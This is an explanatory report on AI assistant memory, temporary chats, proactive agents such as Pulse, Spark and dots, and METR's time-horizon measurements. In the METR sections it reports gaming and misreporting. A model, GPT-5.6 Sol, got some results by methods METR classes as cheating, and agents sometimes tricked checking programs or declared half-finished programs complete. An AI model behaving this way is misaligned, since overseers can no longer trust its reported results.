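Training on chats is the only entry in the table that can change a model's weights, and it changes those of a later model that all users share. Google says the Gemini setting that permits this training, "Keep activity", is on by default for adults.

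### Temporary and incognito chats

A temporary chat, in its full form, neither reads memory nor adds to it, so it starts fresh, as every chat did in 2023. Gemini's temporary chats, introduced with automatic memory in August 2025, work this way, as do Claude's incognito chats, introduced the following month. If the hiker asks for her packing list in either, the information about her diabetes won't carry over to later chats.

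Several similar settings do only part of this:

- ChatGPT's temporary chats can read existing memories if the user lets them.
- Turning off Personal Intelligence for one Gemini chat does the reverse. The chat ignores what Gemini knows, but Google still saves it and may use it to personalise a later one.
- Claude's users can switch off memory for a single chat. Claude then neither uses nor adds to its notes, but the chat stays in the history, where a later search can find it. The user has to decide before sending the first message.

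Microsoft tells Copilot users that if they don't want a conversation to affect later ones, they can delete it from their history afterward. Meta's January 2025 launch likewise relied on users to delete memories they didn't want.

Companies may still store a chat after the assistant has forgotten it. Google keeps temporary chats for 72 hours, uses the last 24 hours of a chat as context for replies, and does not train its models on them. Human reviewers may read some to protect Google, its users or the public. OpenAI may keep a copy of a temporary chat for up to 30 days for safety. On Claude's company plans, Anthropic keeps incognito chats for at least 30 days, and longer if the customer's own retention rules require it.

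At work, those copies can matter more than the assistant's memory. If an employee asks about her insulin in an incognito chat, Claude won't draw on it in later chats, and it won't appear in her own history, but the owner of her company's Claude account can still obtain it through a data export. Employers who use Gemini have been able to block temporary chats since June 2026, according to Google's *Control whether your users can have temporary chats and delete conversations* (2026).

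## What do assistants do between sessions?

An assistant can work from stored memory even when its user has written nothing. Since January 2025, OpenAI, Google and others have released features that check an inbox every hour, prepare a briefing overnight or text the user a suggestion. The model runs only when ordinary software, such as a timer, starts it, and each run is usually a separate session.

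### How a run starts without a message

In an example from OpenAI's *Scheduled tasks in ChatGPT*, a help page, a user writes "Let me know when my package is delivered", and ChatGPT sets up an hourly check of her Gmail account. Every check goes through the same steps:

1. A trigger starts the run. In this case it is a clock.
2. Software puts the task's instructions into the context window, along with anything else the task may use, such as memory, data from connected accounts and the results of earlier runs.
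3. The model does the work. Here it looks through the inbox for a delivery notice.
4. If it finds one, ChatGPT notifies the user by email or on her phone. If not, she hears nothing.
5. Software stores the result for the next run. In some products it also stores the user's reaction.

Without the last step, the user could get the same news about a parcel every hour. OpenAI's monitoring tasks can use information from earlier runs, and they stop once they reach an end condition, such as the parcel's delivery.

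Scheduled checks are wasteful when the events they look for are rare. An hourly check for deliveries runs 24 times a day even in a week with no parcels, and it may report a delivery almost an hour late. On 25 August 2026 OpenAI began letting events in other services start a run. The event can be a new Gmail message, a message in a channel of the workplace chat service Slack, or activity on a pull request (a proposed change to a program's code) on the site GitHub. The other service sends ChatGPT an automatic notice, which starts the run. A busy inbox could start many runs, but OpenAI limits each user to 30 an hour and 720 a day, and may group several events together.

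### Reminders and scheduled prompts

Proactive features differ mainly in how much they let the system decide. With a plain reminder, the user decides both what happens and when. ChatGPT's Tasks, which OpenAI launched on 14 January 2025 for Plus, Pro and Team subscribers, was at first close to a plain reminder. Users could ask for a daily reminder to practise the guitar, or for an overview of the day's financial news when the market closes (Fortune, 2025). A phone alarm could do the first, while the second needs a model to choose and summarise the stories, but the user still picks the subject and the time.

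Google followed in June 2025 with scheduled actions in Gemini, which work much the same way. Microsoft's workplace Copilot and Anthropic's Cowork, a version of Claude for office tasks, can also run saved prompts on a schedule.

OpenAI reworked Tasks in June 2026. Engadget's *ChatGPT now has a hub for scheduled tasks* (2026) describes a new page for managing them. It also describes monitoring tasks, which search the web or the user's connected apps. The user names the subject to monitor, and the model decides whether a change is worth a notification. Free users got scheduled tasks in August. They can have three active at once, and each can run at most once a day, at an approximate time such as the morning. Plus subscribers can have five and Pro subscribers fifteen, running as often as once an hour.

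A task that runs while the user is away may need her approval to send a message or change data in another app, and it then pauses until she gives it. Someone who sets up a task to answer customers overnight may find in the morning that it stopped at the first email. OpenAI advises people whose tasks have stopped responding to check for a pending approval.

ChatGPT can also create a scheduled task that the user didn't request. When a user connects a bank account to its Finances feature, a "Weekly finances update" may appear in her list of scheduled tasks, and she has to pause or delete it if she doesn't want it.

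### Briefings whose content the system chooses

OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Pulse* (2025) announced a feature that did research for users every night and delivered the results the next morning as illustrated cards. Pro subscribers could use it from 25 September 2025. ChatGPT chose the topics itself, using its memories of the user, past chats and feedback, as well as Gmail and Google Calendar if the user had connected them.

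Isaac Seiler, a student who tried Pulse early, had talked to ChatGPT about planning his time off during a grant period in Taiwan. The next day, a card suggested timing his breaks to the dates when train tickets go on sale. He hadn't asked about trains, and said he would never have looked for the information otherwise. A scheduled prompt is unlikely to have produced that card, because he would have had to know to ask about ticket sale dates.

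OpenAI said it had designed Pulse to avoid keeping people scrolling. The cards lasted one day, and the set ended with a message that there was nothing more until the next day. Platformer's *ChatGPT develops a Pulse*, an opinion column, still called it "a new feed to scroll".

Google tested a morning briefing in CC, a Google Labs experiment, and then built Daily Brief on it. Google's *The Gemini app becomes more agentic, delivering proactive, 24/7 help* (2026) introduced Daily Brief on 19 May 2026 for paying subscribers, starting in the United States. Once a user opts in, Gemini collects urgent messages from Gmail and coming events from Calendar, ranks them by the user's inferred goals, and suggests next steps. Pulse could bring in information from outside the user's accounts, such as a tomato variety that suits a small garden, whereas Google describes Daily Brief mainly as a way of sorting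 what is already in them. A poor suggestion from Pulse wasted a few seconds of the reader's time, but if Daily Brief ranks a school's deadline too low, a parent who relies on it may miss the deadline, with nothing in the briefing to alert her.

Pulse lasted less than a year. OpenAI had hoped to extend it to Plus users and eventually to everyone, but its help page, *ChatGPT Pulse*, still listed only Pro users when the company announced the end in June 2026 and gave them 14 more days. OpenAI said it had found proactive features most useful when they were personalised, led to action and let the user steer. It told people who liked the briefings to set one up as a scheduled task. Users then write the standing instruction themselves, but OpenAI's suggested wording asks for anything in their chats and emails that they "might find useful or interesting", which leaves the system to choose nearly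 as much as it did before.

### Three days of feedback

OpenAI described Pulse in enough detail to trace what information it carries from one morning to the next. Suppose a woman has chatted with ChatGPT about growing tomatoes and, months earlier, about building a bookshelf that she has since finished. On Monday morning, Pulse shows her a card on each topic.

| Day | What she did | What the next night's research could draw on |
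|---|---|---|
| Monday | Gave the bookshelf card a thumbs down and asked a follow-up question about tomatoes | The thumbs down, her older chats and memories, and the tomato conversation, which joined her chat history |
| Tuesday | Before 10 pm, asked for free local events at the weekend that would go ahead in the rain | All of the above, plus her request |
| Wednesday | Read the list of events, then deleted her feedback history | Her chats and memories, but no longer the thumbs down |

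On Tuesday, Pulse would probably have left out the bookshelf and might have suggested pots for the tomatoes. By Thursday it could have suggested the bookshelf again, because her old chats about it remained after the record of her dislike was gone. OpenAI deleted each day's cards, except any the user had saved or replied to.

A thumbs down doesn't show why a user disliked something. A user who gives one to advice about building a shelf may have finished the shelf, found the advice bad or not wanted to read about carpentry first thing in the morning, and each reason calls for a different change. OpenAI let users explain their reasons in a text field, but this helps only if they fill it in.

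Her thumbs down affected Tuesday's cards through a stored record that she could view and delete. If she had left on the setting that allows training on her chats, OpenAI could also train on the tomato conversation, but it excluded content from her connected Gmail and Calendar accounts.

Daily Brief has the same thumbs up and thumbs down, and Google says users can steer it with them over time.

### Chatbots that open the conversation

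Chatbots that people create on Meta's AI Studio platform can message a user unprompted in the middle of the day, unlike a briefing, which arrives at an hour the user expects. Business Insider reported on the project in July 2025, based on leaked documents for the contractors who were helping to train the bots. A bot may write first only within 14 days after the user started a conversation, and only if the user sent it at least five messages in that time. If the user ignores the first unprompted message, the bot doesn't send another.

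Those limits keep the bots from writing to strangers. They also select people who have already shown some interest, which would suit a company that wanted to bring users back. The messages don't have to be about a task. A parcel check sends nothing until there is a parcel, but a chatbot that remembers a conversation about films can always ask whether the user has seen a good one lately.

### Standing agents

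A standing agent has continuing responsibility for some part of a user's affairs, and decides at each run whether there is anything to do. A particularly simple example is OpenClaw, an open-source program that people install on their own computers and talk to through services such as WhatsApp and Telegram. According to *Heartbeat*, a page of OpenClaw's documentation, the software sends the model a standard message every 30 minutes by default, or every hour with some ways of connecting to Anthropic's models, with instructions to read a checklist file if there is one, follow it strictly, and not revive old tasks from earlier chats. If nothing needs attention, the model must answer with a code word, and the software discards the reply.

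The checklist might include checking urgent email every half hour and the calendar every two hours. OpenClaw stores the time of each check so it can leave out those that aren't due. It skips the whole run if no checks are due or the checklist file is empty. If the file doesn't exist, the run goes ahead and the model decides what to do.

Between runs, the assistant keeps the checklist, the stored times and, by default, the whole conversation with the user, because each timed run joins that conversation instead of opening a new one. Resending the conversation every time gets expensive. At 50,000 tokens, sending it 48 times a day would use 2.4 million tokens, even on a day with nothing to report. Users can choose to start each run with no conversation history, much as a 2023 chatbot started, though the assistant still reads the checklist. OpenClaw says this cuts the cost dramatically.

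The agent can also edit the checklist if the user asks it to. OpenClaw suggests a line that users can add to the standard message, telling the model to replace the list whenever it becomes stale. An agent with that permission writes part of the instructions it will follow half an hour later. A mistake in one run, such as dropping a check that still mattered, would carry over into every later run until somebody read the file.

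Silence also doesn't always mean that the assistant found nothing to report. OpenClaw discards a reply that begins or ends with the code word if the rest is no longer than 300 characters. If a model wrote "The plumber has moved to 8 am" and then added the code word by mistake, the user would not see the message. OpenClaw also runs the checks without sending the user anything unless she specifies where alerts should go.

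Google's Gemini Spark runs on Google's servers, so it keeps working when the user's laptop is closed and phone is locked. It asks for approval before high-stakes steps such as spending money. Google opened Spark first to selected testers, then to US subscribers to Ultra, its most expensive plan, and then to Pro subscribers in Australia from the end of July (*Introducing Gemini Spark*, 2026).

Google's sample instructions for Spark use both kinds of trigger and leave it different amounts of discretion. In one, Spark copies the details of each flight or hotel confirmation that arrives into a spreadsheet for a trip to Bali, which leaves it little to decide. In another, Spark looks every Friday at eight for local events the user might like, adds them to a running document, and puts up to three that it highly recommends in her calendar, so she may first learn of a concert there. A third has Spark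 read the last 50 emails she wrote, turn them into a style guide and use that guide whenever it drafts an email. As with OpenClaw's checklist, the result of one run becomes part of the instructions for later ones, but here the user has requested it.

### Dots

OpenAI's standing agents, called dots, look for work that the user has not thought of. OpenAI released them on 29 September 2026, a few weeks after Meta launched Muse, an agent with similar aims. Each dot has its own computer and browser on OpenAI's servers. According to OpenAI's *Getting started with your dot*, a dot starts with ChatGPT's existing memory of the user and learns how they like to work.

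*OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent* (Keverenge, 2026) describes a demonstration in which a dot detects that its user is working through dinner, checks the calendar and suggests two meals for delivery, with prices. The user picks one, and the dot prepares the order but waits for approval before placing it. Nobody had scheduled the suggestion or specified its subject. In OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, a dot detects that a television has dropped in price by $300 a few weeks after its user bought one. It reads the shop's price-match policy and starts a refund request once the user agrees.

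When a dot does research that nobody requested, OpenAI gives it tools that can read information but not change it, Keverenge reports. Users can also write rules that block certain actions or require approval for them, and they can watch, redirect or stop work in progress. Read-only tools prevent a dot from cancelling a subscription during this research, for example, but they don't limit how much it reads. An agent that looks for ways to help across someone's email, calendar and chats has a reason to read a lot.

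On 28 October OpenAI started a test in which dots text American Pro users news that may be relevant to them. A dot can text only its own user, and their text conversation shares its memory with the app. Unlike a card inside the app, a text reaches people who haven't opened ChatGPT all day.

OpenAI widened access to dots quickly. At first, only Pro and some business customers could use them, and Pro users in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom had to wait. On 2 December OpenAI extended dots to the cheaper Plus plan worldwide and to Pro users in those European countries. For large organisations, dots were off by default at launch, but since 18 November they have been on unless an administrator opts out. *Dots opens up* (Ortiz, 2026) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had put the narrow release down partly to the computing power that dots need. The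 company attributes the wider release to efficiency gains.

### Use and reactions

The companies have published little evidence of how many people want these features. When OpenAI retired Pulse, it reported "strong engagement with tasks" inside the feature but gave no number. Google cited more than 900 million monthly users when it announced Daily Brief and Spark, but that figure covers the whole Gemini app.

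Reports from individual users differ on whether an assistant can guess what they need. OpenAI tested Pulse with college students before its release and found that many began to see its use only after telling ChatGPT what they wanted. A year later, Ortiz, a reporter who describes herself as one of the biggest sceptics of such agents, set up a dot on her phone, entered nothing else and received observations that she says amazed her. Dots run on a newer model and can draw on more than Pulse could, which may explain the difference. But OpenAI chose which student comments to publish, and Ortiz is one enthusiastic user, so we can't tell from either account how a typical person feels after some months of unrequested messages.

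## How long do AI agents now work on one task?

A long-running agent works towards one goal for hours or days, using tools over many steps. An hourly inbox check does not count, because each check takes only moments. The longest single runs that developers have reported lasted more than a day, but such runs are rare. In early 2026, half of all turns in Claude Code took less than about 45 seconds. A turn lasts from when the agent starts work until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. Headlines about agents that do a week's work refer to the time a person would need for the same task.

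### Human time, running time and time alone

Suppose a developer asks an agent to find a fault in a billing program. A skilled programmer who had never seen the code would need five hours. The agent works for 20 minutes, then asks the developer which of two date formats is right. She answers, and ten minutes later she sees the agent editing the wrong file and corrects the agent. It finishes after another 40 minutes of work.

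The human time for this task is five hours. The agent's running time is 70 minutes, and its longest stretch without human input is 40 minutes. A faster model would shorten the running time, but the task would be just as hard. If the user trusted the agent more, they would leave it alone for longer, even with the same model. Companies tend to advertise running time. The American nonprofit METR publishes the best-known measurements, which are of human time. Only the developers' own usage data show how long people leave agents alone.

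### From Devin to the cloud agents

Cognition, an American start-up, presented Devin in March 2024 as an AI software engineer with its own terminal, code editor and browser. In Cognition's published test, Devin had up to 45 minutes for each of 570 reported faults in open-source programs and fixed about 14 per cent of them. Over the next two years, the larger developers released agents for research, web browsing, programming and office work.

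| Product | Running time its maker reported | What the user does meanwhile |
|---|---|---|
| Devin (March 2024) | Up to 45 minutes in the published test | Watches the agent's screen and corrects it by chat |
| Operator, OpenAI (January 2025) | No figure at launch | Takes over the browser for passwords and payments |
| Deep research, OpenAI (February 2025) | 5 to 30 minutes | Leaves, and gets a notification when the report is ready |
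| Claude Code, Anthropic (February 2025) | 7 hours in one customer's test (May 2025) | Approves actions one by one, or lets them all through |
| Codex, OpenAI (May 2025) | 1 to 30 minutes | Starts other tasks, then reviews the code |
| ChatGPT agent, OpenAI (July 2025) | Almost an hour for one large cupcake order | Interrupts if necessary, and approves purchases |
| Claude Cowork, Anthropic (January 2026) | "Extended periods" | Keeps the desktop app open and can queue more work |

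The figures for deep research and Codex are typical ranges, while the seven hours came from a showcase run. Companies reported longer showcase runs later in 2025. In September, OpenAI reported more than seven hours of independent work by GPT-5-Codex, and Anthropic reported more than 30 by Claude Sonnet 4.5. In November, OpenAI reported more than 24 hours by GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in internal tests. Customers can't tell from any of these numbers how long an ordinary job will run. When Anthropic launched Claude Code, it mentioned tasks that would take a person 45 minutes or more by hand, a figure that is easy to mistake for the agent's running time.

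Cowork initially stopped if the user closed the app. The cloud agents of 2026, such as OpenAI's dots and Google's Gemini Spark, run on the developer's servers, so they keep working after the app is closed. Anthropic sells a similar service, Claude Managed Agents, to companies that want to build their own agents. A company can give the agent a list of criteria in advance, and the service scores each draft against them. One writing tool that uses the service delivers only drafts that meet its criteria, according to Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents*. This scoring replaces some of the checking that a person would otherwise do during the run.

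In September 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* described researchers who use coding agents all day, often in several sessions at once. The company announced that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled human researcher a few days.

### When a run outgrows its context window

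An agent fills its context window faster than a chatbot does, because every file it opens and every test result it receives goes into the window. If each step adds 5,000 tokens, a million-token window is full after 200 steps.

The usual remedy is compaction. When the window is nearly full, the software has the model summarise the work so far, then continues in a new window that holds the instructions, the summary and perhaps the latest steps. *Claude Managed Agents*, an independent guide to Anthropic's service, lists compaction among the service's built-in functions. The summary inevitably leaves things out. If the agent tried a repair at step 40 and found that it broke the invoices, but the summary omits this, the agent may try the same repair at step 250.

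OpenAI trained GPT-5.1-Codex-Max to work across several context windows by compaction, so a single training episode could probably span several windows too. That would make it far longer than an InstructGPT episode, which was a single reply.

Agents also write notes in files outside the context window, such as a list of tests showing which ones pass. Unlike a summary, a file keeps its exact wording, and the agent can reopen it at any time. But a note helps only if the agent recorded the information it later needs and then checks the file.

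With good enough notes, a fresh copy of the agent can take over the whole job. In an arrangement Anthropic described in November 2025, the first session lists every feature the finished program needs, more than 200 in Anthropic's example, and marks them all as failing. Each later session starts with an empty context window. The agent takes a minute or so to read the list and a progress log, which show what the project is for and where the last session stopped. It then builds one feature, tests it, records the result and stops. Anthropic found that without this structure, agents tried to build everything at once and filled the window halfway through a feature, or declared a half-finished program complete.

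Notes pile up over many sessions, and some contradict each other. Anthropic gave its managed agents built-in memory in April 2026, and on 6 May it added a tidying process called "dreaming", as reported in SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic is letting Claude agents ‘dream’* (2026). Dreaming launched as a research preview, and developers had to request access. OpenAI uses the same name for a background process in ChatGPT, but that process describes a person, whereas Anthropic's looks for recurring mistakes and useful lessons in an agent's work.

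A dream runs between sessions, reading the existing notes and a batch of recent transcripts and writing a new version of the notes. The software consultancy Inventive HQ says the process merges duplicates, removes outdated information and keeps the most recent information when entries conflict. It doesn't change the model's weights or the original notes, so a developer can inspect the new version before letting agents use it. This check is useful because the most recent information may be wrong. The published evidence of benefit so far comes from customers. One, quoted in Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents*, says memory across sessions made its document verification 30 per cent faster.

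### How METR measures a time horizon

Running time is a poor guide to what a model can do, because agents work at different speeds and some users will wait longer than others. METR instead measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes skilled people. A model's time horizon is the length of task, by that measure, at which it succeeds half the time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the measure, and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the current version.

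1. METR collects tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. A program can check each result automatically.
2. It pays professionals with about five years' experience on average to do the tasks as quickly as they can. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful times. If one person needs one hour and another four, the geometric mean is two hours, against an ordinary average of two and a half.
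3. An agent attempts each task six times. METR's staff review suspicious successes, in case the agent tricked the checking program.
4. A computer fits a logistic curve, which has the shape of a flattened S, to the agent's successes and failures. The curve gives the chance of success for each task length.
5. The horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50 per cent.

The curve has the formula

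p(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(β · log2(t/h)))

where t is the human time for the task, h is the horizon, and the slope β sets how steeply success falls each time the task doubles in length. When t equals h, the logarithm is 0 and p is one half. Take a model with a horizon of 4 hours and a slope of 0.6. A one-hour task is two doublings shorter than the horizon, so the exponent is −1.2 and the chance of success is 1/(1 + 0.30), or about 77 per cent. An eight-hour task is one doubling longer, and the chance is 1/(1 + 1.82), or about 35 per cent.

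| Human time for the task | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| 1 hour | 77% |
| 2 hours | 65% |
| 4 hours | 50% |
| 8 hours | 35% |
| 16 hours | 23% |

Under a stricter standard of 80 per cent, the same curve gives a horizon of about 48 minutes, a fifth of the four-hour figure.

This model's 50% success rate on four-hour tasks is an average, and its chance of success varies from task to task. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that GPT-5, with a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A user with a particular task may therefore do better to try it twice than to rely on the average.

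A long list of short jobs doesn't count as a long task. METR treats a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could each solve one. Its idea of a long task is work such as debugging a complex system, where each repair uncovers a problem that only someone who remembers the earlier attempts can understand. A bad summary of earlier attempts also does the most damage in tasks like these.

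### From 50 minutes to a working week

In March 2025, METR estimated the time horizon of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then one of the best models, at about 50 minutes. The horizon of GPT-2, from 2019, was two seconds. Over those six years, the horizon doubled about every seven months.

The time horizon has doubled faster since. At the time of AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*, a January 2026 podcast interview with a METR researcher, the figure for Claude Opus 4.5 was 4 hours and 50 minutes. Later that month, METR (2026) enlarged its set of tasks, partly to narrow the margins of error. The revision lowered the upper limit for Opus 4.5 from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times. For models released since 2023, METR's data gave a doubling time of about 129 days (95 per cent confidence interval: 104 to 158 days), as cited in Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*.

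Claude Opus 4.6 followed in February with a horizon of about 12 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, had predicted in January that the record would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. By early March she thought her forecasts were much too conservative, as she explains in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). She doesn't take the 12 hours literally, though. The confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours because the model could do nearly every task in the test, which left few to show its limits. In May METR warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

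A test of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June shows how bad the problem had become. The model got some of its results by methods that METR classifies as cheating, and the horizon depended on what one did with those runs:

- If they counted as failures, it was 11.3 hours.
- If METR left them out, it was 71 hours, with a confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours, as R&D World reported.
- If they counted as successes, it was more than 270 hours, according to eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026).

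METR (2026) considered none of the three a robust measurement. The first is the most useful to someone who wants the work done honestly, but it may understate what the model could do without cheating.

METR then added much longer tasks. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports that in METR's update of 20 November 2026, recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. This fits the earlier figures, since at that pace a 12-hour horizon grows to 40 hours in a little over six months. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), who wrote the update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, also warn in its title that these capabilities are getting harder to measure.

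### Are the tasks too tidy?

METR's tasks come with complete instructions and a clear test of success, which METR agrees most jobs lack. It found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and that their performance dropped substantially when people judged the result as a whole instead of relying on an automatic test. It also says that its human times are for someone new to the project, such as a freelancer in the first week. An experienced employee would be quicker, so a "two-hour task" may take that employee less than two hours.

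In its defence, METR points to its follow-up work, which found exponential growth in other fields too, although the time horizons differed widely between fields. That supports the claim of rapid progress, but not many people's conclusion from the chart that AI may soon replace a large share of knowledge workers. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* describes this conclusion as the usual subtext of posts that share the chart.

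The November update included tasks that call for judgment. Models had to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. This may be because reinforcement learning works best where a program can check the answer.

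OpenAI's internal data are consistent with this. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the company's agents completed 46 per cent of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help. They succeeded at 79 per cent of checks on training runs but failed at 75 per cent of complex programming tasks on the software that runs finished models.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses these data to reach a much harsher verdict. He puts the best horizon on METR's scale, at 80 per cent success, at 26.7 hours in September 2026. That is 133 times his central estimate for real work at OpenAI, which is about 12 minutes. The gap is probably real but smaller than it looks. The 26.7 hours are a conversion from another index of benchmark results, not a measurement by METR, and when Naam compares the same models, the ratio falls from 133 to 33. The result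 also depends heavily on the 80 per cent standard. On OpenAI's own figures, agents still complete nearly half of the tasks that take two to four hours. The company's data are the better guide for deciding what to delegate, while METR's chart is better for comparing one year's models with the next.

### Is half the time good enough?

METR chose a 50 per cent success rate, which seems low by the standards expected of a human worker, partly for statistical reasons. To measure a 99 per cent horizon, it would need many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty ones could spoil the result. METR also says that the 50 and 80 per cent horizons have grown at similar rates, and it expects the same at higher success rates.

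This answers the question about the trend well, but users care more about how long a task a model can complete reliably. In the worked example, a model with a four-hour horizon reached 80 per cent success only on tasks of 48 minutes or less. Whether a 50 per cent success rate is enough depends mainly on how hard it is to check the result. A programmer can run the tests and throw away a bad attempt, while someone who asks for a market report may have to repeat the research to discover that the report is wrong.

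### Too few long tasks

The estimates for the newest models depend on the longest tasks, where the data are weakest. In January 2026 METR's set had 31 tasks of eight hours or more. METR had timed people on only five of them, and the other times were estimates. According to Metavert, reviewers judged at least 16 per cent of apparent successes on tasks of more than eight hours to be illegitimate. METR acknowledges the shortage of long tasks, and its main response was to add longer ones in November.

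Two outside analyses estimated how much this matters. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the results while allowing for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation, but a systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people would move the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. METR also leaves out people who tried a task and failed. Including them makes the tasks count as longer, which raised the horizons by 28 to 47 per cent.

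Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, questions whether multiplying a task's length by the same factor always adds the same difficulty. Using data from 228 tasks and 26 models, he estimated how difficulty rises with the time a task takes a human, instead of assuming a straight line. Difficulty hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes, and rose steadily elsewhere. A model therefore needs much less improvement to get from 3 minutes to 30 than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. The best models were moving through the 2-to-30-minute range in 2024 and early 2025, so some of the growth in that period may have looked more impressive than it was. This can't explain the later growth, because the best models had already passed that range.

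### How long people leave agents alone

The best published data on how long agents work without human input come from Anthropic's February 2026 study of Claude Code, *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds and had barely changed in months. But between October 2025 and January 2026, the 99.9th percentile, the length that only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45. It then fell somewhat, perhaps because the number of users doubled and people returned from holiday projects to more narrowly defined work.

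The rise was smooth, with no jump when Anthropic released a new model. Anthropic concludes that existing models could work alone for longer than people let them. It contrasts its 99.9th percentile with METR's figure of nearly five hours for Opus 4.5, but warns that the two are not directly comparable, because METR's figure is how long the tasks take people. An agent that takes 40 minutes to do a task that takes a person five hours has used its full abilities, so the smooth rise is better evidence for Anthropic's conclusion than the gap between the two numbers.

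People let Claude Code act without step-by-step approval more often as they gain experience. Users with fewer than 50 sessions did so in about 20 per cent of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share was over 40 per cent. But experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for new users. Users who don't approve each action have more need to step in when the agent goes wrong. The most common reason for interrupting was to supply missing technical information or a correction.

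Claude Code also stops by itself to ask for clarification. On the most complex tasks, it did this more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than users interrupted it. About a third of its stops were to offer a choice between approaches. From August to December 2025, interventions by Anthropic's own staff fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session, while the success rate on their hardest tasks doubled.

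Short turns can still add up to a lot of work. In a later study of about 400,000 sessions up to April 2026, Anthropic found that Claude Code users spent an average of 20 hours a week with it.

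## Do deployed assistants learn from use, and what have developers promised?

A new colleague who worked on a project for 20 hours a week would learn a great deal about it in a year. Claude Code can keep notes over the same period, but these, like the memories of ChatGPT and its rivals, leave the model's weights unchanged. The closest confirmed case of learning in the strict sense, where use changes the weights, is Cursor, a code editor whose developers retrain its models several times a day on users' reactions.

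### What changes, the text or the model

A stored note changes what the model reads. A weight update changes the model. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026), a test for agents that do professional work, covers both with one formula, here slightly simplified:

(θ′, s′) = U(θ, s, e)

Here θ is the weights, s is whatever the software stores outside them, and e is new experience, such as a correction from a user. U is the procedure that turns e into changes, and θ′ and s′ are the values afterwards. In an assistant with memory, U changes s but not θ.

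Suppose an accountant asks an assistant for a year-end checklist. It assumes the financial year ends in December, and she tells it that her firm's year ends in March. Her correction could have a lasting effect in five ways.

| Method | What changes | When it takes effect | Whom it affects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | A stored note | In a later chat | The accountant |
| Retrieval | A document in a searchable collection | Once the document is in the collection | Everyone with access to the collection |
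| Periodic retraining on chats | The weights of a later model | At the next release, often months away | All users |
| An adapter for one customer | A small set of extra weights | After a separate training run | Her firm |
| Weight updates during use | Some or all of the weights | Perhaps minutes or hours later | Everyone who shares the model |

Retrieval is the kind of search that Gemini's Personal Intelligence runs over a user's emails. An assistant that retrieves the date from the firm's handbook can get the year end right. But the model itself has not changed, so the assistant may well answer December again if the search misses that passage.

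Periodic retraining changes the model, but hardly in the way the accountant wanted. The next model might learn to ask when a firm's financial year ends, but it probably wouldn't learn that her firm's ends in March, because her chat would be one among millions.

An adapter is a compromise. The best-known kind, low-rank adaptation or LoRA, freezes the original weights and trains a small number of new ones on top. Take one layer of a network whose weights form a square table, W, with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns. To retrain it fully, a developer would adjust 16.8 million numbers. LoRA trains a tall table B with only 8 columns and a wide table A with only 8 rows, and the network then uses

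W + BA

The product BA has as many entries as W, but B and A together hold only 65,536 numbers, or 0.4 per cent as many. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, an article from January 2026, compares an adapter to a sticky note in a cookbook and reports that Google lets business customers customise Gemini with adapters. The method suits small changes but becomes unwieldy for large ones, such as retraining a model for an entirely different subject.

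### Why new training erases old skills

Updating the model's weights during use would help the accountant most, but it can cause catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses old skills when it trains on something new. Researchers described the effect in 1989. It happens because different skills depend on the same weights, so an adjustment that helps with one task can make the network worse at another.

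A model with only two weights can show how this happens. It multiplies its two inputs by the weights w1 and w2 and adds the results. Its first task is to answer 2 when both inputs are 1, and training sets both weights to 1. Its second task is to answer 3 when the inputs are 1 and 0. Training on this task alone raises w1 to 3 but leaves w2 at 1, because w2 is multiplied by 0 and doesn't affect the answer. The model now gets the second task right, but on the first it answers 3 + 1 = 4 instead of 2.

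The weights w1 = 3 and w2 = −1 solve both tasks, and training on a mixture of the tasks would find them. Developers of large models do the same when they blend old training data with new. Other methods penalise changes to weights that matter for earlier skills, or add new weights for each new task. Mixing requires the old data, penalties leave less room to learn, and adding weights makes the network grow. Making models larger does not solve the problem either, since Transformer reports some evidence that larger language models forget more.

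### A separate model for every user

Giving each user their own weights would be expensive even if networks forgot nothing. A model with a trillion one-byte weights fills a terabyte, so separate copies for 100 million users would fill 100 million terabytes. These copies would also be expensive to run. A server can process many people's messages at once because they all need the same weights. With personal models, it would have to load different weights for each person, and much of that saving would disappear. Adapters are much cheaper because each takes up about as much memory as a short phone video, but each still needs its own training and testing.

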